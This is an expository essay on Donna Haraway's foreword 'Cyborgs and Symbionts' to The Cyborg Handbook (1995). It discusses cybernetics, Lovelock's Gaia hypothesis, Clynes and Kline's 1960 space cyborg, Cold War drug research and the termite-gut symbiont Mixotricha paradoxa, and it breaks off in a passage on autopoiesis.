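# Donna Haraway's Foreword to The Cyborg Handbook (1995), "Cyborgs and Symbionts"

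## The foreword, its author and the cyborg before 1995

"Cyborgs and Symbionts: Living Together in the New World Order" is the American scholar Donna Haraway's foreword to *The Cyborg Handbook*, which Routledge published in New York in 1995 (pages xi to xx). A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is an organism joined to devices that take part in its self-regulation. Haraway also uses the word more broadly for mixtures of organism and machine. Her examples in the foreword include the whole planet, a killer machine from film, an astronaut re-engineered for space and a microbe from the gut of a termite.

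Chris Hables Gray (1995) assembled *The Cyborg Handbook*, which runs to 540 pages, with the assistance of Heidi J. Figueroa-Sarriera and Steven Mentor. Smits, in an encyclopedia entry on cyborgs, counts forty-three original and reprinted articles in it. Gray was a NASA Fellow in Aerospace History in 1994–95, which may help explain why the book includes so much of the early space literature.

Haraway is a historian of science whose doctorate is in biology. She told the sociologist Nicholas Gane (2006), in *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?*, that she left developmental biology partly because all her cells were dying in the laboratory, but mainly because she had come to see biology as a practice with its own culture and history. She moved to the group of the theoretical ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson, whose reading included Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's mathematical theory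 of communication, the philosopher Simone Weil and Virginia Woolf. Hutchinson had taken part in the Macy conferences, the meetings of the 1940s and 1950s at which cybernetics took shape, so when Haraway makes fun of cybernetics in the foreword, she is making fun of part of her own education. In 1980 she joined the History of Consciousness program at the University of California at Santa Cruz to teach feminist theory.

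### Feedback, cyborgs and figures

In the foreword, Haraway assumes that readers already know what cybernetics is. The literary scholar Bruce Clarke points out in *Gaia as cyborg* that she includes episodes from its history but never defines the word.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication by feedback in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the 1940s. In feedback, the result of a system's action returns to the system and changes what it does next. With a thermostat, for example, the boiler comes on when the room cools below the setting, and the resulting warmth switches it off. Homeostasis is the use of feedback to keep a quantity near a set value. A human body keeps its temperature close to 37 degrees by sweating when too hot and shivering when too cold.

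People in the 1950s were excited that one diagram (measure, compare, correct) fits both cases. The diagram doesn't specify metal or flesh, so an engineer can put a device into one of the body's own loops. The result is a cyborg in the strict sense. A "demand" pacemaker, for example, senses whether the heart has beaten within a set interval and sends a pulse only if it has not. A wooden leg has no such feedback loop, but it might well qualify under the looser definition used by the handbook's publisher, "an entity that mixes the mechanic and the organic". Haraway's usage is looser still. The strict sense remains useful because some things she says about cyborgs hold for any mixture, while others require a feedback loop.

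Haraway uses "technoscience" to mean science and technology seen as one activity, together with its money, institutions and politics. In conversation with Thyrza Nichols Goodeve (1997), in *How Like A Leaf*, she discussed OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse into which researchers had transplanted a human tumor-producing gene so that it would reliably develop breast cancer and pass the gene to its young. OncoMouse is an animal, a research instrument and a trademark, and Harvard University obtained a US patent on it in 1988. A description of only its biology or its legal status would therefore be incomplete.

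A "figure" is a real thing that is also an image through which people think about their world. Haraway writes in *The Haraway Reader* (2004) that figures "collect up hopes and fears and show possibilities and dangers." OncoMouse is both a mouse and a figure. Haraway told Goodeve that it suffers "so that I and my sisters may live", which gives it the role of Christ. She grew up Catholic and says that symbol and flesh have been tied together for her since she was about four.

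Three years before the foreword, Haraway wrote about the chimpanzee HAM as a cyborg in *The Promises of Monsters* (1992): "There could be no more iconic cyborg than a telemetrically implanted chimpanzee." The US space program sent HAM on a suborbital flight on January 31, 1961. His name was an acronym for Holloman Aero-Medical, the institution that launched him. The public knew him only as #65 until he came back alive, because the authorities did not want people worrying about the death of a famous animal with a name. His handlers called him Chop Chop Chang, which Haraway takes as evidence of the racism that ran through the program.

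HAM may not have been a cybernetic organism in the engineer's sense. Telemetry sends readings of the body to the ground but regulates nothing. The capsule that supplied his air is a better candidate for part of a feedback loop. Haraway argues that animal, instruments, weapons program and publicity made up a single thing, which no one could understand by studying the chimpanzee alone. This seems right as a point about technoscience, but it does little to establish that HAM was a cyborg in the engineer's sense.

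### The manifesto of 1985

By 1995 Haraway was the best-known writer on cyborgs because of one essay, "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985). After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, the collective that ran the journal *Socialist Review* had asked her and several others to write five pages each on what socialist feminism should now do. She told Gane that a conference of new Left movements in Yugoslavia also pushed her to think about information technology across national borders. She had wanted to call the essay the "Cyborg Manifesto", as a joke on Marx, and used that title when she reprinted it in a 1991 book.

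Haraway (1991), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, defines the cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" that belongs to social reality as well as to fiction. She builds her case on three boundaries that, she says, had broken down in the scientific culture of the United States by the late twentieth century:

- **Human and animal.** Language, tool use, social behavior and mental events had all served as proof that humans stand apart, and none of them settles the matter any longer.
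- **Organism and machine.** Older machines did not move or design themselves. Newer ones have made it unclear what is self-developing and what someone designed from outside.
- **Physical and non-physical.** Haraway treats this as a special case of the boundary between organism and machine. Microelectronic devices are tiny, they are everywhere, and they work by signals that nobody can see.

Haraway's 1985 essay is famous for its machines, so it is easy to overlook what it says about the breakdown between human and animal. In the essay, the cyborg appears in myth "precisely where the boundary between human and animal is ..." This idea is important to the foreword, which places a microbe with no machine parts beside the astronaut.

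The setting was the arms build-up of Reagan's first term. Reagan had announced a plan in 1983 for defenses against nuclear missiles, which its critics called Star Wars, and American cruise missiles were arriving in Europe. Haraway calls modern war "a cyborg orgy" run on C3I, the military's abbreviation for command, control, communication and intelligence, and puts C3I at $84 billion in the US defense budget for 1984. That figure looks high, since it would be more than a third of US defense spending that year, which was roughly $227 billion. Perhaps it uses a very broad definition of C3I. Her argument depends only on the weaker claim that the armed forces were spending heavily to join people and computers into single systems, which there is no reason to doubt.

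Haraway writes that the main trouble with cyborgs is that they are "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", and of state socialism too. But illegitimate offspring, she adds, are often unfaithful to their origins. Most of the manifesto's politics depends on this claim, because feminists and socialists should keep away from the cyborg if a technology always serves the purposes of those who paid for it, and can take it over only if it doesn't. Haraway's example of a cyborg society was the Livermore Action Group, which brought together engineers, witches, Christians, Leninists and others to protest against the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California.

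*The Promises of Monsters* offers some evidence that this works, which a metaphor about disloyal children does not. In 1987 anti-nuclear demonstrators at the Nevada test site wore T-shirts with the picture of the whole earth seen from space. Haraway observes that the picture exists only because the space race put a camera on a satellite. The demonstrators had turned a product of Cold War rocketry against Cold War weapons. In her account the image kept its earlier meanings, and the protesters were fighting over which meaning would win. She admits that the day's action did not impress her much as an exercise of power. The example shows that an image can be turned against the project that produced it, but not whether a missile guidance system can be.

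Readers often took the manifesto to be more cheerful than this. In the introduction to *The Haraway Reader*, Haraway complains that too many of them saw the ramblings of a "blissed-out, technobunny, fembot", when she had meant a nearly sober socialist-feminist statement that remembered war. In the interview with Gane, she called the cyborg a military and late capitalist project, and named as a major parent the "electronic battlefield" of Robert McNamara, US defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War. She also insisted that cyborgs open radical possibilities. The manifesto places the cyborg in a "post-gender world", a phrase she had backed away from by 2006 because she was nervous that people had turned it into a utopia where being a man or a woman no longer matters. These remarks date from eight years or more after the foreword, so they are weak evidence of what she thought in 1995,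 although those about the cyborg's military origins repeat what the manifesto had already said.

Between the manifesto and the foreword, Haraway came to welcome symbiosis, but in a different sense of the word. In the manifesto, "symbiosis" is a psychoanalytic term for the infant's supposed fusion with its mother, and Haraway writes that the cyborg "has no truck with" it. As late as 1992 she listed "symbiotic fusion" among the relationships she hoped to think beyond, along with domination and colonial protection. The foreword's title gives symbionts equal standing with cyborgs, using the biological term for an organism that lives in lasting physical association with another of a different kind. The two partners may remain distinguishable, which is presumably why Haraway could welcome the biological idea after rejecting the psychoanalytic one.

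### "Living Together in the New World Order"

The phrase "new world order" in the subtitle comes from American politics. President George H. W. Bush used it before Congress on September 11, 1990, less than six weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He meant that with the Cold War ending, the great powers could act together against an aggressor under international law. He used it again on March 6, 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Many people took the phrase as a euphemism for a world with one superpower left.

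Haraway doesn't explain why she chose these words in any of the passages Clarke quotes from the foreword, so any account of them is interpretation. "Living together", the easier half to interpret, is what "symbiosis" means in Greek. The botanist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis in the 1870s as the living together of unlike organisms. The subtitle therefore combines his definition with a president's slogan.

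The slogan is most likely ironic. Haraway had written in 1992 that what followed the Cold War was "not the end of nuclearism, but its dissemination", a view Bush did not share. The handbook also has a chapter on the Gulf War, so its contributors were thinking about the war. If the slogan is ironic, Haraway is using the subtitle to ask how different kinds of beings are to live together in a world that its most powerful state has just declared to be in order. The subtitle may also be a pun on "the New World" in its old sense, the Americas. Haraway used the phrase that way in the 1992 essay when writing about Indigenous peoples of the Amazon who were demanding a part in every negotiation over their land, and order in that New World began with conquest. Such a pun would be typical of Haraway, but the evidence for it is thin.

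### The foreword by page

Haraway, in *Cyborgs and Symbionts*, opens by saying that two sorts of being "seem at first glance to belong in incompatible universes" and do not seem able to share one evolutionary story. The repeated "seem" is a signal that she is about to argue the opposite. Clarke gives page numbers for his quotations, and from them the order of her examples is clear as far as page xviii:

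| Pages | Matter |
|---|---|
| xi | Gaia, the earth as a self-sustaining living system, and the Terminators, the shape-shifting warriors of a ruined future |
| xii–xiv | The earth of James Lovelock, the atmospheric chemist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis; his background in the space program and the energy industry; the planet as it looks from outside |
| xv–xvi | Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined "cyborg" in 1960 for a human adapted to space; Kline's drug research and its Cold War sponsors; the Macy Foundation's support |
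| xvii–xviii | The biologist Lynn Margulis and the microbe *Mixotricha paradoxa*; a quotation from Margulis and Dorion Sagan on the first cells with nuclei as loose confederacies of bacteria |

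## The living planet and the space-bound cyborg

Gaia and the shape-shifting Terminators, the two beings in the foreword's first sentence, have almost nothing in common. Haraway writes that they seem to call for different kinds of story, set in different sorts of time and place.

The Terminators come from James Cameron's films of 1984 and 1991, in which a US defense computer turns on humanity and builds machines to hunt the survivors. FreedomLab, in *How the cyborg deconstructed the modern worldview*, describes the killer as living tissue over a metal skeleton, which is right for the first film. But Haraway's shape-shifter is the liquid-metal model from the second, which has no living parts, so an engineer would call it a robot. Her planet is also hard to classify as a cyborg, because it is full of life but has no obvious device.

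Haraway connects such beings by tracing cyborgs to Cold War cybernetics and space research. She calls Lovelock's earth "the natural habitat, and the launching pad, of other cyborgs" (page xiii), then discusses the astronaut whom two hospital researchers designed in 1960. The Terminator also fits this history, since its fictional maker is a Cold War weapons network.

### Lovelock's hypothesis

James Lovelock was a freelance chemist and inventor whose clients included NASA and Royal Dutch Shell. In the 1960s NASA wanted a way to tell whether there was life on Mars, and Lovelock proposed analyzing the planet's air. On a lifeless planet, gases that can react with one another have mostly done so already. The earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react in sunlight, so something must keep replacing the methane, and most of the replacement comes from microbes.

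Lovelock then made the much bolder claim that living things help keep the whole environment in a state that suits life. In 1969 he named this hypothesis Gaia, after the Greek earth goddess. Haraway quotes his 1979 book, which defines Gaia as the biosphere, atmosphere, oceans and soil, together forming a "feedback or cybernetic system" that "seeks" the best physical and chemical conditions for life.

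Many biologists objected to the word "seeks". Natural selection can explain why bodies regulate their temperature, because those that did it badly left fewer offspring, but it can't explain regulation by the earth in the same way, because the earth has no offspring or competitors. In the early 1980s Lovelock and Andrew Watson replied with Daisyworld, a mathematical model of a planet where black and white daisies, the only life, regulate the temperature without aiming to. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and cool them. Under a weak sun the black daisies do better because they are warmer, and as they spread they warm the planet. As the sun brightens, the white daisies take over and cool it. The temperature therefore stays close to the best one for daisy growth across a wide range of sunlight.

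So a planet could regulate itself without having a purpose. Haraway's argument doesn't depend on whether the real earth does this. She is interested in what kind of thing Lovelock had described and who was in a position to describe it. She enjoys the fact that Gaia came from a man who had worked for NASA and an oil company, and not from "a vegetarian feminist mystic suspicious of the cold war's military-industrial complex."

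### From the planet to the "global species"

Haraway first calls the planet a cyborg. Lovelock's earth was a self-regulating system that, in her words, "terminally blurred the boundaries among the geological, the organic, and the technological" (page xiii). The whole earth is therefore a cyborg if the term means a self-regulating mixture of life and technology.

Lovelock's definition of Gaia lists living things, air, oceans and soil but no technology, which makes it hard to call the earth a cyborg. Factories and power stations are now part of the planet, but any regulation by Gaia had been going on for billions of years before them. Haraway seems to find the technology in the instruments and concepts through which Lovelock knew the planet. She says that he saw the earth as "a systems engineer gestated in the space program and the multinational energy industry" would see it. That makes the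 cyborg earth a good example of a figure in her sense, but not a cyborg in the strict sense, because the planet's feedback loops would run just as well if nobody had invented cybernetics.

She argues that people could see this cyborg only "from the outside, from above" (page xiv). Seeing it required rockets, cameras and the habit of treating a planet as a system. Those who built all this, she writes, "became the global species, in which they recognized themselves". She means that a fairly small number of people in the space age's technical projects took their own achievement for humanity's. In the story they told about it, a hunter picks up the first tool, and his descendant becomes "the potent tool-weapon that seeds other worlds".

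The article that introduced the word "cyborg", Clynes and Kline's *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), is good evidence for this. Clynes and Kline begin by saying that space travel "invites man to take an active part in his own biological evolution." Although they were writing about implanted pumps and drug doses in *Astronautics*, an American magazine for rocket engineers, they presented the work as an event in the history of the species and ended by promising "a new and larger dimension for man's spirit". They discussed no weapons, but they noted that Soviet researchers were working on many of the same problems.

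Haraway's claim about the view from outside is shakier. Lovelock had worked out his argument about atmospheres by the mid-1960s, before the famous color photographs of the whole earth, using measurements of other planets that astronomers had made from the ground. He had to imagine the earth from a distance, but his argument didn't depend on anyone going there. Clarke also objects that Gaia can be observed from places other than orbit, although he grants that NASA's pictures dominated how people imagined it for decades.

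Clarke cites the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour, who says in *Facing Gaia* (2017) that Lovelock, by taking "the point of view of nowhere", showed that no such point of view exists. Lovelock's approach explains the paradox. He looked at the earth as a stranger would, as one planet among several, and found that its living things had made the air. Anyone who studies that air also breathes it, so by looking from outside, Lovelock found that he was inside what he was studying.

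Haraway would probably agree with much of this, though Latour was not answering her. In a 1988 essay she had attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. They differ over what the outside view did to Gaia. Haraway argues that it turned the planet into a trophy of the space program, with Man "looking back at his earthly womb and matrix", while Latour argues that it undermined itself. Latour's account fits the chemistry better, but most people saw the photographs, which fit Haraway's account better.

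### The cyborg of 1960

Haraway writes that "space-bound cyborgs were like miniaturized, self-contained Gaias" (page xv). Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who invented these cyborgs, worked at Rockland State Hospital, a psychiatric hospital in Orangeburg, New York. Clynes was its chief research scientist and Kline its director of research. They had met by chance in 1956, according to the website A Future Worth Thinking About.

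Clynes and Kline ask the reader to imagine a fish that wants to live on land. It could carry a little water along, but a clever fish with a good laboratory would build itself a device for breathing air. An astronaut in a sealed cabin is like the fish carrying its water, and "the bubble all too easily bursts." Supplies are also a problem. Clynes and Kline estimate that an astronaut needs 10 pounds a day (2 of oxygen, 4 of fluid and 4 of food), which comes to 3,650 pounds, or about 1.7 tonnes, per person on a one-year flight.

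They therefore proposed changing the astronaut. Cooling the body would slow its metabolism so that it consumed less. A fuel cell running in reverse would split carbon dioxide, remove the carbon and return the oxygen, so that the lungs could stop working ("Don't breathe!"). A shunt would return urine from the ureters to the veins once its poisons had been removed. The comparison with Gaia works well here, because materials circulate inside the astronaut much as they do around the planet.

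Their definition is narrower than most later ones. A cyborg is an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenous" means from outside the body. The added parts must join in the body's self-regulation, and must do so without the person having to think about it. Their clearest example is a loop for controlling blood pressure:

1. A sensor reads the systolic pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat.
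2. A controller compares the reading with a reference value chosen for the conditions in space.
3. The difference determines how much of a drug the device injects. An adrenergic drug, which acts like adrenaline, raises the pressure, and a vasodilator lowers it by widening the blood vessels.
4. The pressure changes, and the sensor reads it again.

If *r* is the reference and *p* is the reading, the difference is *e* = *r* − *p*. For illustration, let *r* be 120 millimeters of mercury. If *p* falls to 105, *e* is +15 and the device gives the adrenergic drug. If *p* rises to 135, *e* is −15 and it gives the vasodilator. In the simplest version, the dose shrinks as *e* approaches zero. The loop doesn't determine *r*, and Clynes and Kline acknowledge that their system presupposes knowledge of the best blood pressure for an astronaut.

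For the injections they had a real device, a capsule developed by S. Rose that works by osmosis. Water seeps through a membrane into a salt solution, which expands and slowly pushes the drug out. About five years earlier, researchers had implanted one under the skin of rats weighing 150 to 250 grams. It was 7 centimeters long and 1.4 centimeters wide, and it weighed 15 grams, or 6 to 10 percent of a rat's weight. The same share of a 70-kilogram astronaut's weight would be 4 to 7 kilograms. By 1960, capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 milliliters a day for 200 days, or 2 milliliters in all.

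A photograph in the article shows a 220-gram rat with its pump in place. Ashley Dunn called this animal "the first cyborg", and mistakenly called it a mouse, in a *New York Times* column that Carder-Russell (1997) reposted to a mailing list. The rat did not meet Clynes and Kline's own definition of a cyborg, because the pump released its drug at a rate that did not depend on the rat's condition. They write that the capsule would form a control loop in combination with "sensing and controlling mechanisms", but they describe none in the rat, and the blood-pressure cyborg was still a proposal.

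On July 11, 1960, two months before the article appeared in *Astronautics*, *Life* magazine printed Fred Freeman's painting of a cyborg exploring a distant planet. The web page *1960 – Cyborg – Kline and Clynes* reproduces the painting with a later book's caption, which adds the detail of electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers to relieve the tedium of the journey. Clynes kept a large copy of the painting on his wall for years.

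### Kline, the CIA and the Macy Foundation

Much of the article is about drugs, which were Kline's field. Time described him as a pioneer of tranquilizers who had won a Lasker award, a leading American prize for medical research, by 1957. The astronaut's emergency pump contains reserpine, the tranquilizer that had established his reputation. "Psychic energizers", Kline's name for early antidepressants, were to keep the crew awake for all but a few hours a day on flights of a month or two. He and Clynes were also working on a preparation to make people easier to hypnotize, so that drugs and hypnosis could be "symbiotically combined". Haraway's title pairs cyborgs with symbionts, and the 1960 article happens to use a related word in a very different sense.

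Haraway links this kind of drug research to "Cold War agendas, including CIA-sponsored research on behavior control" (page xvi). She adds that the liberal foundations were "liberally involved", especially the Macy Foundation, which had paid for the Macy conferences on cybernetics.

The CIA certainly sponsored such research. *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) records a US Senate hearing on it. In his 1979 history, available from the DRCNet Library, John Marks dates LSD's arrival in America to 1949 and writes that intelligence agencies, chiefly the CIA, later subsidized and shaped much of the research on it. Some of the program was not research in any ordinary sense. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA collaborator George White posed as a bohemian artist, lured people to an apartment and gave them LSD without their knowledge.

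Haraway's account of the Macy Foundation is also fairly well supported. The foundation was a medical charity, and the American Society for Cybernetics dates its first conference on feedback to March 8–9, 1946. The historian Benjamin Breen told Michigan Public (2024) that by about 1952 the CIA was co-opting the circle around these meetings, whose members had also become interested in hypnosis, "truth drugs" and psychedelics. The foundation also published the proceedings of a 1959 conference on LSD, *The use of LSD in psychotherapy* (Abramson, 1960). Their editor, Harold Abramson, had himself taken CIA money for LSD research.

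There is much less evidence about Kline himself. The American Society for Cybernetics does not list him among the 1946 meeting's attendees, and the cybernetics conferences ended in 1953, three years before he met Clynes. His known support was more public. In an interview with Healy in *The evaluation of psychotropic drugs*, Jonathan Cole, who worked on the early evaluation of psychiatric drugs, remembered Kline as a "crusader" and thought that the philanthropist Mary Lasker had funded him. The National Library of Medicine holds a record of Kline testifying to a House subcommittee about the cost of large drug trials.

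None of this rules out CIA money. The agency destroyed most of its files on the program in 1973, and TRANSCEND's *Top Psychologist's Personal History of MK-ULTRA* describes three or four private medical foundations that secretly passed on its money, and many recipients who said they didn't know where it came from. Haraway may also have meant something weaker. Clarke ties Kline personally to the CIA research when he introduces his quotation from her, but her own phrase could refer to the field in which Kline worked. Without a document that names Kline, the link is best treated as unproven.

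### "Free to explore"

The article is better evidence for Haraway's suspicions than Kline's funding. Clynes and Kline say that an astronaut who must constantly adjust machines to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine." The cyborg's devices would handle such chores automatically, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel." This is persuasive for blood pressure, because the body already regulates it without conscious effort and nobody feels less free as a result.

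Clynes and Kline thought an astronaut might well have a psychotic episode on a long voyage, and they admitted that no automatic device could fully handle it. The emergency pump would hold reserpine and a phenothiazine, a strong antipsychotic. But patients in this state often deny that anything is wrong and refuse treatment, so Clynes and Kline proposed letting people on earth or another crew member trigger the injection.

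The blood-pressure device senses and corrects one quantity inside the astronaut, but in the psychosis plan, people on the ground regulate the astronaut. They watch the astronaut's behavior, compare it with what they consider sane, and inject a drug when the difference is too great. Haraway's "self-contained" doesn't fit this cyborg, since one of its most important loops runs through a control room on earth.

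Clynes and Kline could reasonably have defended drugging a psychotic astronaut against their will. Such an astronaut could kill everyone aboard, and doctors on earth also treat some patients against their will in an emergency. An astronaut might even agree to the arrangement before launch, though Clynes and Kline did not suggest asking. They also gave the astronaut some control over drugs, including the option to be made unconscious after an accident that caused extreme pain. Still, they left the hardest question about freedom to whoever held the trigger, and did not discuss how that person might misuse it.

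Clynes was still describing the cyborg as a form of freedom when Chris Hables Gray interviewed him for the handbook. He told Gray that he had wanted a concept of people who could free themselves from the constraints of their environment "to the extent that they wished". Kline thought the new word sounded like a town in Denmark. Gray, who had been a graduate student of Haraway's, had assumed that Clynes was dead. He recalls in *Homo Ciborg* that Clynes turned out to be living in the same small Californian town as Haraway.

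In the same interview Clynes maintained that becoming a cyborg does not alter human nature. He said it changes a person's ability to feel emotions "no more than riding a bicycle does". This was easier to defend in 1960, when he and Kline proposed to adapt the body without changing heredity. But Clynes later imagined further stages, which Dunn lists. Cyborg II would train the emotions through mental exercises, Cyborg III and IV would alter the genes, and Cyborg V would separate the mind from the body. Dunn doubted that a protected human essence could mean much after changes to sex, mental capacity and emotional range.

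Dunn's doubt seems right for the later stages. A bicycle leaves its rider's emotions alone, whereas Cyborg III would change the genes to widen human emotions. Clynes has a better case for the astronaut of 1960, although even that astronaut's energizers and tranquilizers were meant to act on mood. Clynes asked whether the person inside the system would still feel as a human being does, while Haraway asked what kind of system it was, who had paid for it and what story it let its builders tell about themselves. An astronaut with ordinary feelings could still be part of the "great travel epic" she describes.

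## The microbe that is many organisms

After the astronaut, Haraway discusses *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives in the gut of a termite and can't swim without the bacteria attached to its surface. Nobody designed this mixture of organisms, and it has no machine parts, but Haraway's title pairs symbionts with engineered cyborgs.

The example came from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who worked with Lovelock on Gaia and also argued that cells with nuclei began as mergers of bacteria. Haraway introduces her as "one of the formulators of the Gaia hypothesis" (page xvii), but Clarke notes that Haraway concentrates on Margulis's work on merged cells.

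### What *Mixotricha* is

The Australian biologist J. L. Sutherland described Mixotricha paradoxa in 1933. The name means roughly "the paradoxical one with mixed-up hairs", because the organism seemed to have both flagella (long whips) and cilia (short hairs that beat in waves). Biologists had not thought that one protist, a single-celled organism with a nucleus, could have both. In 1964 L. R. Cleveland and A. V. Grimstone examined it with an electron microscope and found that the "cilia" were spirochetes, thin, corkscrew-shaped bacteria.

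In the chapter *Sympoiesis* of *Staying with the Trouble*, Haraway (2016) quotes Margulis's census of the cell. On the surface, Margulis counted about 250,000 small spirochetes, about as many rod-shaped bacteria, and 200 spirochetes of a larger type. The cell also had many round bacteria inside it, where most nucleated cells have mitochondria, which use oxygen to release energy from food. With the host cell, that makes five kinds of organism.

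In *Functional division of labor in motility, lignocellulose digestion, and nitrogen metabolism* (2025), Fu, Liu and colleagues worked out what the main partners do. They picked single *Mixotricha* cells out of termites, cut off the front of some with a microblade, and sequenced the DNA of the bacteria attached there. They also sequenced the bacteria living inside the cells and recorded which of the cells' own genes were active.

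| Partner | Where it lives | What it appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Mixotricha*, the host, 0.3 to 0.5 millimeters long | Termite hindgut | Digests wood; steers with four flagella |
| *Propulsinema*, a spirochete | Host's surface, one end inserted into it | Propels the cell; turns nitrogen gas into a usable form |
| *Synergitannerella*, a rod | Host's surface, beside the spirochetes | Breaks down parts of wood that the host's enzymes do not |
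| *Endomicrobiellum*, a rod | Inside the host | Supplies nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and nine amino acids; receives three amino acids |

There is strong evidence that spirochetes move *Mixotricha*. According to *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, it stops moving when starvation or antibiotics disable them. The article also calls this the only known case of surface bacteria moving their host, but that is true only of spirochetes, because in 2007 Yuichi Hongoh and colleagues identified a quite different bacterium that propels another termite-gut protist, *Caduceia versatilis*.

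The 2025 study revises Margulis's account. The inner bacteria are rods. They are poor substitutes for mitochondria because they lack an enzyme needed to break down sugar in the usual way and seem to depend on the host for fuel. The host probably gets energy from its own hydrogenosomes, shrunken descendants of mitochondria that work without oxygen. The main spirochete belongs with other termite-gut species, not in the genus of the syphilis bacterium as Margulis thought. Earlier genetic work had also found three kinds of spirochete on the surface, which would bring the total to six kinds of organism.

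Fu and colleagues inferred most of these exchanges from genes rather than measuring them. They estimate recording perhaps 60 percent of the host's genes, so the host may have abilities they missed. They also saw spirochetes and rods inside its food vacuoles, the compartments where it digests wood, which suggests that *Mixotricha* eats some of its partners.

Haraway's own descriptions are mostly sound. In "Otherworldly Conversations" (1992), she reports two kinds of moving spirochete and calls *Mixotricha* an "obligatory confederacy", a fair summary of what biologists then knew. But in the introduction to *The Haraway Reader* she places it in "a south Australian termite". The termite, *Mastotermes darwiniensis*, lives only in northern Australia, and Fu and colleagues collected theirs at Darwin, on the north coast. In the same sentence she calls *Mixotricha* a parasite, although protists like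 it turn wood into acetate, which feeds the termite. Neither mistake appears in the passages Clarke quotes from the foreword, and neither affects Haraway's argument. The word "confederacy" is more questionable, since it suggests a treaty among equals, while some of the organisms in this partnership eat others.

### Cells made by merger

Symbiogenesis is the origin of new kinds of cell or organism through the permanent merger of symbionts. The Russian biologist Konstantin Mereschkowsky proposed it early in the twentieth century, and Margulis revived it in the 1960s. One cell takes in or invades another, and both survive. The inner cell keeps dividing, and the two cells come to rely on substances that the other makes. Over many generations, the inner cell loses genes it no longer needs and other genes move to the host's nucleus, until the inner cell can't live alone.

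Mitochondria, and the chloroplasts that capture sunlight in plant cells, still carry a little DNA of their own, which resembles that of free-living bacteria. By the 1980s this had persuaded most biologists that both began as bacteria. Margulis also believed that flagella descend from attached spirochetes, and *Mixotricha* seemed to show how that might have happened. Few biologists accept her view, since flagella have no DNA of their own. Haraway seems to have kept the idea, because in 2016 she still listed "undulating whips" among the parts of the complex cell that arose when microbes fused.

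On page xviii, Haraway quotes *Origins of Sex* (1986), by Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan. The passage describes the first nucleated cells as "loose confederacies of bacteria". Each member copied its own DNA, divided, and stayed in contact with the others "in a fairly informal manner". Margulis and Sagan use "informal" to mean that the number of partners varied. The community became a recognizable single cell only as its members grew more integrated.

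Haraway had quoted the same passage in the 1992 essay, where she wrote that protists like *Mixotricha* seem to show such mergers "in mid-stream". Its later partners do seem to be at different stages of integration. The inner bacterium's genome has shrunk to about 1.15 million DNA letters, while those of the two main surface bacteria, at 3.9 and 3.2 million, are about as large as those of free-living relatives. The main spirochete also has some 200 broken genes, which Fu and colleagues think may be an early sign of deeper dependence. But *Mixotricha* can't be a leftover from the first merger, since its ancestors already had nuclei and mitochondria.

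### If mixture is normal

In the 1992 essay, Haraway uses *Mixotricha* to attack the idea that an organism is a single thing that owns itself. The creature "makes a mockery of the notion of the bounded, defended, singular self", she writes. Earlier in the essay she quotes Charles Cantor, who ran one of the centers of the Human Genome Project and told an audience in 1988 that with physical maps of human DNA "You own the genome at this point." *Mixotricha* has several genomes, so it is hard to say what owning *the* genome would mean in its case.

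Applied to cyborgs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Animals, plants and fungi consist of cells with nuclei.
2. Those cells descend from mergers between different kinds of organism.
3. So there was never a pure organism for technology to contaminate, and engineers did not introduce mixture into life.

This is a good argument against the objection that cyborgs are impure, but it doesn't answer objections to what a particular device does or who controls it.

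*Mixotricha* also shows that the usual tests of individuality can give conflicting results. It swims as one body, but its DNA comes from at least five kinds of organism, and some of its partners may end up as food. Whether it counts as one individual depends on which of these facts one cares about. In 2016 Haraway described it as "not one, not five, not several hundred thousand" but a model holobiont (a host and its microbes functioning together).

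She goes too far when she adds that living things "do not precede their relatings". The surface bacteria have free-living relatives, and their ancestors presumably lived without *Mixotricha*. Those ancestors were products of earlier relationships, as Haraway could reply, but the partners would still be older than this relationship. Fu and colleagues were also able to sequence each partner separately, so the boundaries between them have not disappeared.

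Being joined to a bacterium differs from being joined to a machine mainly because bacteria reproduce. Natural selection can act on generations of hosts and bacteria together, which is how they come to fit each other. A patient's children don't inherit a pacemaker. Pacemakers do improve from one model to the next, partly because of what happens to patients, so in a loose sense the device and its users evolve together. But engineers, companies and regulators decide on those improvements for reasons they can explain, whereas the spirochete and its host came to live together without anyone choosing it.

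The difference matters most for control. No one decides how *Mixotricha* gets its nitrogen, but someone had to choose the target in Clynes and Kline's blood-pressure device, and someone on the ground could trigger their antipsychotic pump.

Haraway blurred this difference in a later essay, "Cyborgs to Companion Species", where she wrote that the machine and organism in Clynes and Kline's rat were "joined in a symbiosis that transforms both", through circuits controlled by feedback. The pump may have transformed the rat, but the pump stayed the same. The bacterium inside *Mixotricha*, by contrast, has lost much of its genome as a result of living there.

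### Clarke's objection

Clarke's main criticism concerns one word. Haraway calls the earth "auto-poietic" three times in the foreword. The word appears once more, without the hyphen, in the passage from *Origins of Sex*, where she glosses it in brackets as "self-maintaining". Lovelock's own word for Gaia was "homeostatic". Clarke concludes that she took "autopoietic" from Margulis, who had sent her the manuscript of a forthcoming book, *What Is Life?*

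The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the concept of autopoiesis in the 1970s to define what makes a system alive. An autopoietic system continually produces its own components and boundary. A bacterium, for example, makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes those molecules. Machines are "allopoietic", meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A car factory makes cars, but people build and repair the factory.

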